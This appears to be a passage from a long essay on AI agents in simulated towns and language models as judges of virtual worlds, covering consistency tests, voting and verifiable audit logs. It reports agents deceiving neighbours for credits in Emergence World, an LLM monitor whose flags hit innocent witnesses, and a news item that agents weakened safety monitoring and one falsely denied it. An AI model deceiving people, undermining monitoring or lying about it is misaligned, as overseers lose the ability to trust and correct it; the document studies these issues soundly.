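*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) put groups of 10 to more than 1,000 AI agents into Minecraft. The paper describes a typical mistake in which one agent asks another for a pickaxe, hears "Sure thing!" and never gets it, because the second agent has gone exploring. The first agent may then try to mine with a pickaxe it doesn't have. This fails in Minecraft because the code finds no pickaxe. In Concordia, the attempt might succeed if no component tracked tools and the game master relied on what the agents had said.

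One experiment tested whether agents would obey a law and could change it. It had 25 ordinary residents, three campaigners who argued either for or against taxes, and an election manager, also an AI agent. The constitution required residents to put 20% of their belongings into a community chest. Each run lasted 20 minutes and had ten tax seasons, five before the constitution could change and five after. In each season, residents received a signal to pay within 20 seconds.

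Residents and campaigners commented on the constitution at the five-minute mark. The election manager turned their comments into amendments at six minutes, residents voted at seven, and everyone received the new constitution at ten. Because residents could vote only on the amendments the manager drafted, the manager had considerable power over the result.

Before the change, residents paid about 20% on average. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the amendments lowered the rate to 5–10%, and residents then paid about 9%. Payments rose with pro-tax campaigners.

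The researchers ran each version four times with each kind of campaigner. In one control, they froze the constitution whatever the residents wanted, and payments stayed about the same. The campaigners therefore seem to have changed payments by changing the law, since their arguments alone had little effect. In another control, they removed the agents' modules for social awareness, goals and checking their beliefs against the game. Payments then rose after the amendments even when the campaigners opposed taxes.

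There were no police and no penalty for an agent that kept everything. Many people would probably pay less than 20% under those conditions, especially after hearing three campaigners attack the tax. The experiment is good evidence that these agents follow a written rule and adjust when its text changes, but weak evidence about why people obey. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their agents lack strong drives such as survival and curiosity. They also note that the underlying models learned from existing human knowledge, so the simulation cannot show how institutions such as democracy first arise.

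### Emergence World

More recent agent societies run for much longer. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes one of them, the AI Village, from an observer's perspective. The Village has grown from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight, but it is not a controlled experiment.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) is much better documented. It ran five copies of a town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Everything else was the same, including the agents' roles and the laws against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Agents had to maintain their energy or die. They could propose new laws at the town hall, where a proposal needed 70% approval to pass.

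| Town | Survivors | Crimes as a share of actions | New articles in the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |

*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports 180 crimes in the Grok town, which died out within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents were mostly peaceful but never voted, and they died out too. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favor, and passed articles on subjects such as taxing inaction.

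The Claude town also had the most confirmed deceptions, even excluding 11 that were part of declared experiments. Typically, an agent that still had credits told its neighbors that it had none and would shut down unless they sent one. But the ten Claude agents lived for all 15 days, or 150 agent-days, while the Grok agents lived for at most 40 agent-days in total. The rates were therefore similar, at 0.12 deceptions per agent-day in the Claude town and at least 0.10 in the Grok town. The Gemini agents also lived for all 15 days but had far fewer deceptions.

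Akkil and colleagues found these deceptions by having a language model flag suspicious statements and then checking those statements against the town's records. In the mixed town, only 12 of 28 flags were confirmed. Some false flags were on agents who had truthfully reported a theft or a fire, so an administrator that punished every flagged agent would have punished witnesses.

The mixed town also voted to create a new resident named Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, and the survivors spent days preparing a welcome protocol and a letter, but Lux never appeared. LambdaMOO's residents also depended on the wizards to carry out their votes.

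These results are not a ranking of the companies' best models, because the researchers used cheaper versions and reported one representative run per town. They did repeat the runs and say the broad outcomes were consistent.

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town on a smaller scale, using only Grok agents. In the original, agents could report crimes at a police station, but the reports had no effect and nothing else enforced the laws. When the researchers ran their own version three times without enforcement, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33, so a single run is a poor guide to how many crimes to expect. In their second study, an agent named Anchor committed 90% of all crimes. Its profile, taken from the original town, included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". The profile does not fully explain the crimes, because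 Anchor committed only three in the original mixed town, where Gemini played the role.

### Whether simulated residents behave like people

Emergence World shows why it is hard to learn about people from such simulations. Towns with the same laws and roles flourished or died out depending on which model their residents used. At most some of those towns can resemble a human one, and the results alone do not show which.

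A common objection is that model-driven characters resemble one another, because characters that run on the same model share its knowledge and habits, however different their biographies are. A 98% approval rate over 58 proposals would be very unusual in a human town. A simulation could also easily leave out the unusual people who often cause an administrator the most trouble, such as the player who spends a month looking for a loophole or refuses to pay out of spite.

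Another objection is that the characters comply too readily. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), six agents gather resources on a small grid while an "Overseer" eliminates four of them over 40 turns. *Internal vs. External* (2026) includes the agents' instructions for a similar world, in which every ten turns the Overseer removes whoever has contributed least. Those instructions include the rule that agents must contribute to stay alive. Agents that work hard and never rebel may just be following the researchers' instructions.

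Although the agents in the Grok towns broke the law constantly, Anchor was arguably too obedient as well, because it followed its profile instead of the law. In the third study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties, and the median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Most people would probably change their behavior after far fewer penalties.

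One reply is to make the characters more varied. *Persona Generators* (2026) presents a method for this and tests it in Concordia against four alternatives, including a set of 100,000 personas based on American demographics. *DeepPersona* (2025) creates much more detailed profiles and reports that they bring simulated survey answers closer to real ones. This is useful evidence against the first objection, but it does less to answer the second, because someone who tells a pollster that taxes are fair may still evade them.

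A better reply would compare simulated residents with real people in the same situation. Vezhnevets and colleagues called this the gold standard in 2023, provided that the model could not have learned the answer in training. They cite studies in which language models reproduced the views of particular groups and showed human-like biases in economic experiments. But they add that a model that is accurate on one question may be inaccurate on another, and that it may reproduce stereotypes of a group instead of its members' real experience. They had not yet tested whether Concordia's characters show the personality traits designers give them.

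Some apparent validation is circular. In a Project Sid simulation with 50 agents, the agents' opinions of one another correlated strongly (0.81) with how likeable their profiles made them. A language model scored both the opinions and the profiles using the same prompt, so the result shows that agents can pick up each other's personalities, but not that people would judge the agents the same way.

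Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared their agents with the finding that people are deterred from crime more by the certainty of being caught than by the severity of the punishment. When they guaranteed that a reported crime would be proven, crime fell in four of five pairs of runs. Agents other than Anchor committed 11 crimes instead of 28, while Anchor kept committing them. The result matches the human finding only partially at best, because the researchers also told the agents that proof was certain, and the agents may have reacted to that statement alone.

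The same researchers tested a dishonest administrator by letting an organization belonging to one group of agents run the town. It hid its own agents' crimes and upheld all 55 of its false accusations. The other groups filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, but nobody proposed removing any of the cheating group's agents, although they could have. Human players might have quit or gone to the press. An operator that relied on such a simulation could badly underestimate how strongly people would react to an unfair administrator.

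Simulated residents are more useful for testing the administrator. A designer could repeat Alice's purchase 1,000 times and count how often the game master lets her spend coins she doesn't have. The result would not depend on whether Alice behaves like a person. Human players could use any loophole a simulated resident finds, but they may also find some that every simulated resident missed.

For such tests, the residents should run on a different model from the game master. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* used Gemma 2 for both roles, which is convenient but risky when researchers are testing the game master. If Alice and the game master share a model, they will probably accept the same bad arguments, and Alice may not object to a ruling that a human player would contest at once.

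## Language models as judges: are like cases decided alike?

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller tells of a king named Rex who tries to give his country new laws and fails in eight ways. Fuller derives a principle from each failure. Rules should be general, public, clear and stable. They should not contradict one another, demand the impossible or punish people for what they did before the rules existed. Officials should apply the rules as announced.

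A model that administers a virtual world mainly threatens two of these principles. An update can change how the model applies a rule without changing the rule's text, which undermines stability. The model may also follow the announced rule in some cases and depart from it in others. Classifiers also do badly on publicity and clarity, because their real rules are hidden in their weights.

Consistency follows from Fuller's duty to apply rules as announced, and he doesn't list it separately. If two players do the same thing and the administrator suspends only one, at least one of the decisions normally departs from the rule. The exception is a rule so vague that it permits either decision, such as a ban on "antisocial behavior".

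### Four kinds of inconsistency

Suppose a town forbids residents to obstruct one another, and someone stands in a doorway while a friend inside bandages a wound. Language models could judge this case inconsistently in four ways. A model might find a violation on one run and none on the next, even though the operator sent it exactly the same text. It might change its answer if the complaint reads "blocked the door" instead of "stood in the door". Another company's model might give a different answer, and so might a new version of the original model released next month.

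An operator can easily test whether a model's rulings vary between runs or wordings by submitting the same case again or rewording it. Differences between versions are harder to find, because operators can't query an old version once its supplier has withdrawn it.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a score $z_i$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

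$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. At a temperature of 1, a one-word verdict with a probability of 70% will appear in about seven runs out of ten. Lower temperatures favor the highest-scoring token more strongly, and at zero the program always picks it. Even then, the same request often gets different answers on different runs.

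Part of the reason is rounding. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down twice. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that up to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result slightly.

Rounding makes results vary only because the additions don't always happen in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab. Servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the same request can get slightly different token scores in different batches. A ruling about a doorway may therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. Everything the model writes afterwards builds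 on that token, so two runs can end in opposite verdicts.

Engineers can fix this. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removes most of the problem. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes other methods, which reduce speed somewhat. With one of them, LLM-42, the slowdown is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need exactly repeatable answers, so an operator could use it for bans but not for ordinary conversation.

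But making a model's answer to each wording more repeatable can make its answers differ more between wordings. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model finds a violation 55% of the time when the complaint reads "blocked" and 45% of the time when it reads "stood in". The two wordings then get different verdicts about half the time. At a temperature of zero, each wording always gets its more likely verdict, so the two verdicts always differ. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) confirms that a model can gain one kind of stability while losing the other.

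### Hard cases, asked twenty times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) is the best-known test of whether models decide the same case the same way on repeated runs. It used 500 decisions of American federal appeals courts in which one of the three judges had dissented. A language model summarized each case in five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on each side's best arguments, and changed the names so that the tested models would be less likely to recognize the case. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro then decided every case 20 times at a temperature of zero.

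Claude gave each answer at least once in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini in 50.4%. A legal expert who compared opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis. In one case about commercial speech, for example, the law allowed a restriction only if it went no further than necessary. The models sometimes answered that the restriction met this test and sometimes that it didn't.

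These percentages overstate the risk to any one litigant, because a single differing answer in 20 was enough to count a case as unstable, and many of the unstable cases for GPT-4o and Gemini were nearly unanimous. But 20 identical answers don't prove that a case is stable. A model with a 5% chance of giving the other answer on each run would still give 20 identical answers about 36% of the time.

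Claude was by far the most stable model, but only 52.9% of its answers agreed with the real court's, about the same share as GPT-4o's.

Those models are now about two years old, but newer ones still give inconsistent verdicts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times each, at a temperature of zero. It gave the same verdict every time for 40 prompts. For the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of outcomes changed between otherwise identical runs, though it deliberately compared two systems of almost equal quality.

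Some current models are much more consistent than others. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three of them grade the same 15 Thai bar-exam answers three times each, again at a temperature of zero. It measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877.

An operator that tracks only overall accuracy could miss how much individual decisions vary between runs. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 tried five times to identify who or what had written each of 1,240 Reddit comments. Its accuracy was always between 29.9% and 31.1%, but it gave the same answer all five times for only 32.6% of the comments. A yes-or-no verdict leaves far less room for variation than guessing an author, so a judge's decisions should change less than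 this. Still, whether a particular player is banned could depend on the run, even if the judge's overall accuracy is steady.

A model's verdicts on the same answer seem to change mostly in close cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a model that gives the probability that an answer meets a grading criterion. When Jev graded the same set of answers five times, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. For each of these verdicts, the average probability was between 40% and 60%.

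### The same facts in other words

In 2024 an American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, asked language models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues tested whether such answers depend on how the question is worded. They gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes, each worded nine ways. The model gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

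An operator is unlikely to see a result that bad now. Most of the models were small, and several had no training in following instructions. Some of the wordings also confuse people, such as asking whether the model disagreed that John was not covered. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But even reversing "yes or no" to "no or yes" changed some models' answers, and a party who can choose the wording can keep rephrasing the question until the answer suits them.

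The study also shows why consistency should not be valued for its own sake. When the researchers asked the plain yes-or-no question, three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes. They treated every litigant alike, but their answers did not vary with the details of the cases.

Recent models handle innocent rewording better. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five model families on ten moral dilemmas, each worded two ways, and every family gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of the ten. Ten pairs are too few for a precise rate, and wording designed to mislead is a harder test, as the bogus physics in the Call of Cthulhu experiment showed. The study also tested ten dilemmas in which only the people's demographic details changed. GPT-5.5's verdict changed in two of them, or in one when it reasoned first. For a resident, a verdict that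 changes with demographics is worse than one that changes at random, because it may put the same people at a disadvantage every time.

### Other models and other versions

Changing the model can change a world's rules in practice. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that Gemma 4, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 mostly agreed on how to label posts but differed systematically. For example, Gemini 3.5 labeled as pornography some posts that Gemma 4 had called sexual or figurative. If a world punishes pornography more severely than other sexual content, switching from Gemma 4 to Gemini 3.5 would increase the penalty for those posts.

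*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) suggests that the choice of model may do more harm than random variation within one model. It also calls a model's agreement with itself (86%) comparable to human evaluators' agreement with one another (81%). This comparison favors the model, since two people who disagree may each be perfectly consistent. It would be fairer to ask the same person twice, with enough time in between to forget the first answer.

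Even retraining a model on the same data can change its decisions. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a classifier for toxic text 40 times, changing only the random seed, which set some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. For 34% of the test statements, at least two of the 35 versions with about equal accuracy disagreed. These statements included some on which all the human annotators had agreed. The rate was about 35% for statements attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% for statements attacking women or men.

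Gomez and colleagues compare disagreement between versions of a model to a judge deciding a third of all cases by flipping a coin, which is too harsh because a statement counted as disputed even if only one of 35 versions differed from the rest. Two versions chosen at random disagreed on 8.3% of statements, which is a better estimate of how many decisions would change after retraining. Most of the test statements also came from collections designed to be difficult, so ordinary chat should cause fewer disagreements.

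But this kind of arbitrariness is very hard for a resident to detect. Once an operator has chosen a version, it gives the same answer every time, so an appeal that runs it again will confirm the first decision. To find out whether the decision was arbitrary, somebody would have to train other versions and compare their decisions.

An operator who uses a language model hosted by another company may be unable to tell why its results have changed. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) repeated a test of Claude Opus 5 and found that the score fell by more than the three earlier runs had differed from one another. The researchers could not determine whether the company had changed the model or whether the model's answers varied more than those runs suggested.

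### GPT-5 and the federal judges

Two studies by the law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran seem to contradict this. The later one, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), gave GPT-5 a dispute that 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann.

In this invented case, a woman is badly injured in a car that her friend is driving. Her damages for pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life come to $750,000. Nebraska law lets her recover the full amount, but Kansas law limits her to $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

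Half the versions of the case are set in a Wyoming court, which follows a firm rule of applying the law of the state where the accident happened. The others are set in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which of the two people seemed more likeable, which made eight versions.

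GPT-5 decided each version 25 times at a temperature of 1 and reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs. The judges did so in 52% of their decisions. Differently worded instructions that told GPT-5 it was taking part in an experiment made no difference.

Only about half of the judges followed the law overall, but the published counts for each state give a more favorable picture. Under Wyoming's firm rule, 10 of 13 judges followed the law, compared with 22 of 48 under South Dakota's looser standard. The overall figure therefore comes mostly from the looser standard. Posner and Saran doubt that this standard has only one correct answer, so some of the judges marked as wrong may have used discretion that the law gave them.

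GPT-5's 200 correct runs all came from eight versions of a single dispute, so they don't show that it would decide 200 different disputes correctly.

Other models did less well, and a newer one was not always better:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released after GPT-4o, always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always chose the law of the state where both people lived. Its decisions were therefore consistent within each court, but the Wyoming ones were wrong. An operator that upgraded from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 would have reversed most of its correct Wyoming decisions without changing the rules.

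The earlier study, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 federal judges had decided. The researchers varied whether the defendant was likeable, which is legally irrelevant, and whether an earlier decision favored upholding the conviction. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. When the earlier decision supported conviction and the defendant was likeable, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only 40% of the judges did.

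Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students did in the same experiment. That is broadly right, but the published differences imply that GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when precedent favored reversing them. It may have tended to agree with the lower court, as Posner and Saran also suspect.

### Clear rules and close cases

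The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of cases. When a clear rule settles a case, the model gives the right verdict such a high probability that rounding errors and even random sampling almost never change the result. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose cases on which experienced judges had split, so the probabilities of the two verdicts were often close and a small variation could decide the result.

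GPT-5 is also newer than the models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested, and it reasons at length before it answers. Some of its advantage must come from these differences, since older models made mistakes on the same car accident case. Neither study shows how consistent GPT-5 would be on the 500 hard cases.

An administrator has to decide both clear and close cases. If the log is reliable, it is easy to tell whether a player entered a locked house without a key, but it is often hard to say whether someone in a doorway was being antisocial. Residents will probably contest close decisions more often, so rulings on appealed disputes will be less consistent than a test on ordinary cases would suggest.

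### Taking a vote

An obvious remedy for random variation is to run the model several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose a model is wrong 30% of the time on a certain case and each run is independent. A majority of 11 runs is wrong only if at least six of them are:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{11-k}\approx 0.078.$$

Using the majority verdict from 11 runs instead of the verdict from a single run lowers the error rate from 30% to about 7.8%. It also lowers the chance that two players with identical facts get different verdicts from 42% to about 14%.

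The calculation depends on the model usually being right about that case. If it misunderstands a dialect and is wrong in 70% of runs, the majority of 11 runs will be wrong about 92% of the time. In the Wyoming case, all 11 GPT-4.1 votes would have gone against the law. An average error rate of 30% can also hide this problem, because the model might be wrong every time in 30% of cases and right every time in the rest, and voting would then change nothing. If a case is evenly balanced, the majority decision is as random as a single run and costs more.

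Using several companies' models would help with errors specific to one model. In the study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, all three models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 cases, though about 11 or 12 would be expected if their instability were unrelated. However, the models agreed with one another in 70–79% of their answers and with the courts in only about half, so they probably shared some leanings. The summaries may have contributed to this by making one side sound stronger.

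A vote is also fair only if the operator fixes the number of runs in advance. If a player can resubmit a request freely, a model that refuses it 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of allowing it at least once in ten attempts. An operator that wanted to remove a player could likewise rerun the case until the model returned a ban.

The margin is perhaps the most useful result of a vote. A verdict of 11 to 0 can still be wrong, but 6 to 5 is a strong sign that the case is close and that a person should look at it. Posner would leave such cases entirely to people. In an April 2026 lecture, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that if a close call comes down to a coin toss, a person should make the call, because others can then dispute the result.

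### Whether a judge should always follow the rule

Lawyers call the strict application of rules formalism. Legal realists reply that judges also consider fairness and consequences, and many of them think judges should. In the car accident case, for example, applying Kansas law would cost a badly injured woman $500,000, and the human judges chose Nebraska law more often than the legal rules required. Two of the judges in Wyoming openly relied on a public policy exception.

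Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that nobody can apply a rule without making value judgments. A sign banning vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but less clearly covers ambulances or baby strollers. To decide, a judge has to consider what the ban is for. A model could be consistent by turning away every ambulance, but people would die as a result.

Posner and Saran also make a different argument for human discretion. GPT-4o decided the war crimes case much as students did. Few people would want students as judges, they argue, so GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals. This argument is weak because students may be worse judges in most respects and still be better than professionals at ignoring a defendant's charm, which had no legal bearing on the appeal.

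The case for discretion is much stronger in situations that a rule's author never considered. Suppose a game suspends anyone who abandons three matches in a week, and a player with epilepsy leaves three matches because of seizures. A consistent model would suspend this player along with those who left because they were losing. A human administrator might make an exception for this player, although some administrators would also use that discretion to favor their friends.

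An operator can often be both fair and consistent by writing the exception into the rule, so that anyone with a medical emergency gets the same treatment. No operator will foresee every exception, so somebody needs the power to make new ones and a duty to explain them. A model whose verdict varies randomly from run to run can't replace this power, because it would spare the player with epilepsy only by luck and would be just as likely to spare someone who quit out of spite.

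Instructing a model to use discretion may not be enough. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide the war crimes case as a legal realist. It still upheld the conviction, and used policy arguments to justify its earlier result. Newer models may respond better, but an operator should test this before promising residents that its model takes their circumstances into account.

### One judge in every world

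Consistency can also cause harm when many worlds use the same judge. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a serious moral wrong in itself. If one employer rejects an applicant for an arbitrary reason, the applicant can try elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same algorithm, that reason shuts the applicant out of every job. Different algorithms trained on the same data can have a similar effect.

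Suppose ten virtual worlds each wrongly ban 1% of their honest residents. If their judges make unrelated mistakes, practically nobody loses access to all ten. If the worlds all use one model that wrongly bans the same people in each, 1% of honest residents lose access to all ten, even though the total number of wrongful bans is the same.

This is a real possibility for virtual worlds, because many operators buy anti-cheat software and language models from the same few suppliers. It also weakens one of the oldest justifications for an administrator's power, that an unhappy resident can leave. A resident whose accent or controller confuses a model gains little by moving to another world that uses the same model.

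Creel and Hellman's argument is a reason for different worlds to use different judges. It does not count against consistency within a single world, where residents compete under the same rules and can fairly expect the same treatment. Using different judges would also help some real cheats, who could look for the world whose model was worst at catching them. That seems a smaller harm than excluding an innocent person from every world, since each world can still ban the cheats it catches.

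## Published rules and audit logs: making a model's decisions checkable

To show that an administrator decided two similar cases differently, a resident needs the rule and a record of both decisions. If the administrator is a model, "publishing the rules" can mean at least four things, and residents learn very little from some of them.

### What an operator can publish

The written policy of the town in the earlier example forbids residents to obstruct one another. Residents can learn from it roughly how to behave, but not what will happen to someone who blocks a doorway to protect a wounded friend.

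The operator also gives the model instructions, which are usually longer than the published rules. They might define obstruction as standing in someone's way for more than 30 seconds. Residents who read the instructions learn much more about what leads to a penalty, but troublemakers can also use them to avoid one, for example by stepping aside after 29 seconds.

Worked examples show the model how to decide particular cases. The operator can include them in the instructions or use them to train a classifier. For residents, they are like precedents. An example in which the friend's guard goes unpunished would answer the question the policy left open. But real examples often contain other people's conversations. Roblox, for example, could hardly publish the grooming messages Sentinel uses for comparison.

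Nobody can read a rule from a model's weights, but people who have the weights can run the model. A resident who wonders whether a joke counts as harassment can test it on the model before telling it to anyone. The same access lets someone test thousands of insults to find one the model misses, a risk Roblox accepted when it released its voice classifier.

An operator that publishes only the policy has therefore published only part of the rule it applies.

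### A model that reads the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two language models that anyone can download and that read a developer's written policy each time they decide a case. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that changing an ordinary classifier's policy usually means retraining it. In one software library, the developer supplies the policy as the system message, which sets the model's task, and the reply ends in VIOLATION or SAFE, according to the library's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*.

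An operator can change a published rule by editing a sentence and test the change the same day. Suppose the model finds violations in 140 of 1,000 old cases. The operator adds "unless the person is protecting someone", runs the cases again and gets 120 violations. The drop of 20 might be 26 cases newly cleared and 6 newly flagged. The operator should read those six first, since adding an exception should not create new violations. Some of them may only reflect random variation between runs, so the operator should also run the old text twice to measure that variation.

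This also lets the operator publish the exact text that the model reads, and a resident with suitable hardware can run the same model on a disputed case. However, the text that works best for the model may not be the one that residents find clearest. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) advises developers on how to write policies for the model and how long to make them. Decisions also still depend on the model's weights, which determine how it interprets "protecting".

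A model can read a policy and still apply it incorrectly. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. These scores may understate how well the models apply each policy. If a test has five policies and counts only answers that are right on all five, a model that is right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%. But OpenAI also acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of examples did better on complex tasks. An operator who wants rules that people can read may therefore have to accept less accurate decisions than a trained classifier would make.

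### What to write in the log

Suppose the town suspends a resident named Nadia for three days because she blocked a shop's only exit while another resident, Tom, was trying to leave. A useful log entry would look like this:

| Field | Nadia's entry |
|---|---|
| Rule version | Obstruction policy, version 7, with the model's instructions and examples |
| Evidence | Nadia's and Tom's positions from 20:14 to 20:17, and their chat |
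| Model version | The exact model file, its settings and the software that ran it |
| Output | Violation, three-day suspension |
| Stated reason | Nadia blocked the only exit for 94 seconds |
| Reviewer | None before the suspension; on appeal, reviewer 12, who took six minutes |

The rule version lets Nadia check that the rule was in force before she stood in the doorway. She can see from the evidence what information the model lacked, such as that her wounded friend was inside the shop. The model version and settings let someone rerun the case. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) notes that developers can set how much the models reason before answering, so the same model may give a different verdict at a different setting. The last field would help ARC Raiders players, who cannot tell a careful rejection from an automatic one.

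The log also has to include cases in which the model found no violation. If it lists only penalties, readers can't see when the model lets players it favors block doorways.

According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one agent then falsely denied it. A log of an AI administrator's decisions must therefore be kept where the administrator cannot alter it.

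### Fixing a rule without revealing it

Operators have good reasons to keep some rules secret, especially in anti-cheat work. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains how an organization can prove that it followed a rule while keeping the rule secret. The paper's aim, which it calls procedural regularity, is for decisions to be made under an announced set of rules that are applied consistently.

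They argue that openness alone would not achieve this. If the signs that trigger a tax audit were published, tax cheats could use the list to avoid one. Even if the rule is public, a person who was audited may wonder whether an official followed it or singled them out. Testing a system from outside, by changing the inputs and watching the outputs, is weaker than examining its design.

Their first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which is like a sealed envelope. In the board game Diplomacy, players write down their moves in secret and a game master keeps them in an envelope until everyone has finished, so nobody can change a move after seeing another player's. A simple digital version is

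$$c = H(k, m),$$

where $m$ is the file, $k$ is a long random number called the opening key, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. The operator publishes $c$ and keeps $m$ and $k$. Later it can reveal them, and anybody can recalculate the code. Finding a different file and key that give the same code is practically impossible. The key also prevents guessing. If the file contained only "suspend" or "clear" and there were no key, anyone could calculate both codes and see which one matched.

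A sealed move can still be illegal. In Diplomacy, the game master checks that the moves are legal, and the players have to trust her. Kroll and colleagues' other main tool, a zero-knowledge proof, could replace her check, because it lets a player prove that a sealed move is legal without revealing it.

### Nadia's suspension

In January the town publishes commitment $A$ to its policy, including the instructions and the model's weights. In March, when the model judges Nadia, the town publishes commitment $B$ to the evidence and $C$ to the decision. It then adds a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a policy $P$, evidence $E$, decision $D$ and keys for which

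$$A=H(k_A,P),\quad B=H(k_B,E),\quad C=H(k_C,D),\quad D=F(P,E).$$

$F$ means running the model on the evidence under the policy. The town sends Nadia the evidence, the decision and their two keys, but not the policy. Her computer can check that the evidence she received is what the town sealed, and that the sealed policy gives a suspension when applied to it. Since $A$ dates from January, she also knows nobody wrote the policy with her in mind. If Tom was cleared of the same conduct in February under the same $A$, she knows the town didn't use a gentler policy for him.

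If she sues, a court can order the town to open $A$. A town that lost or destroyed the key could not prove what its policy was, and Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court might then assume the worst.

The proof does not show that the evidence is true. If someone at the town had changed 9 seconds to 94 before sealing $B$, every calculation would still be correct. The town can make this much harder by publishing a commitment to everyone's position records every minute, before anyone is accused. The town could also cheat by sealing both a strict policy and a lenient one in January, then using whichever suited the case. To prevent this, it should name a single policy commitment in advance and use it for every resident.

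Random choices need the same care. Kroll and colleagues apply their method to the American visa lottery, where even full disclosure could not prove that officials hadn't fixed the draw. A town could similarly rerun its model until it got a suspension. It can prevent this by calculating all the model's random choices from one starting number, or seed, that neither side controls. The seed could be the next number from a public source such as NIST, the American standards institute, which publishes a new one every few minutes.

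### How far proofs of a model's work have come

The proof must cover every step of the calculation, so in 2017 $F$ had to be fairly simple. A large language model does billions of calculations for each token. Proofs for such models are now possible, but they still take a lot of computation.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November, a prototype with which a provider commits to a model and then proves that a response came from it. The same month, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presented another system and compared it with FlashProve and two earlier ones, zkLLM and zkGPT:

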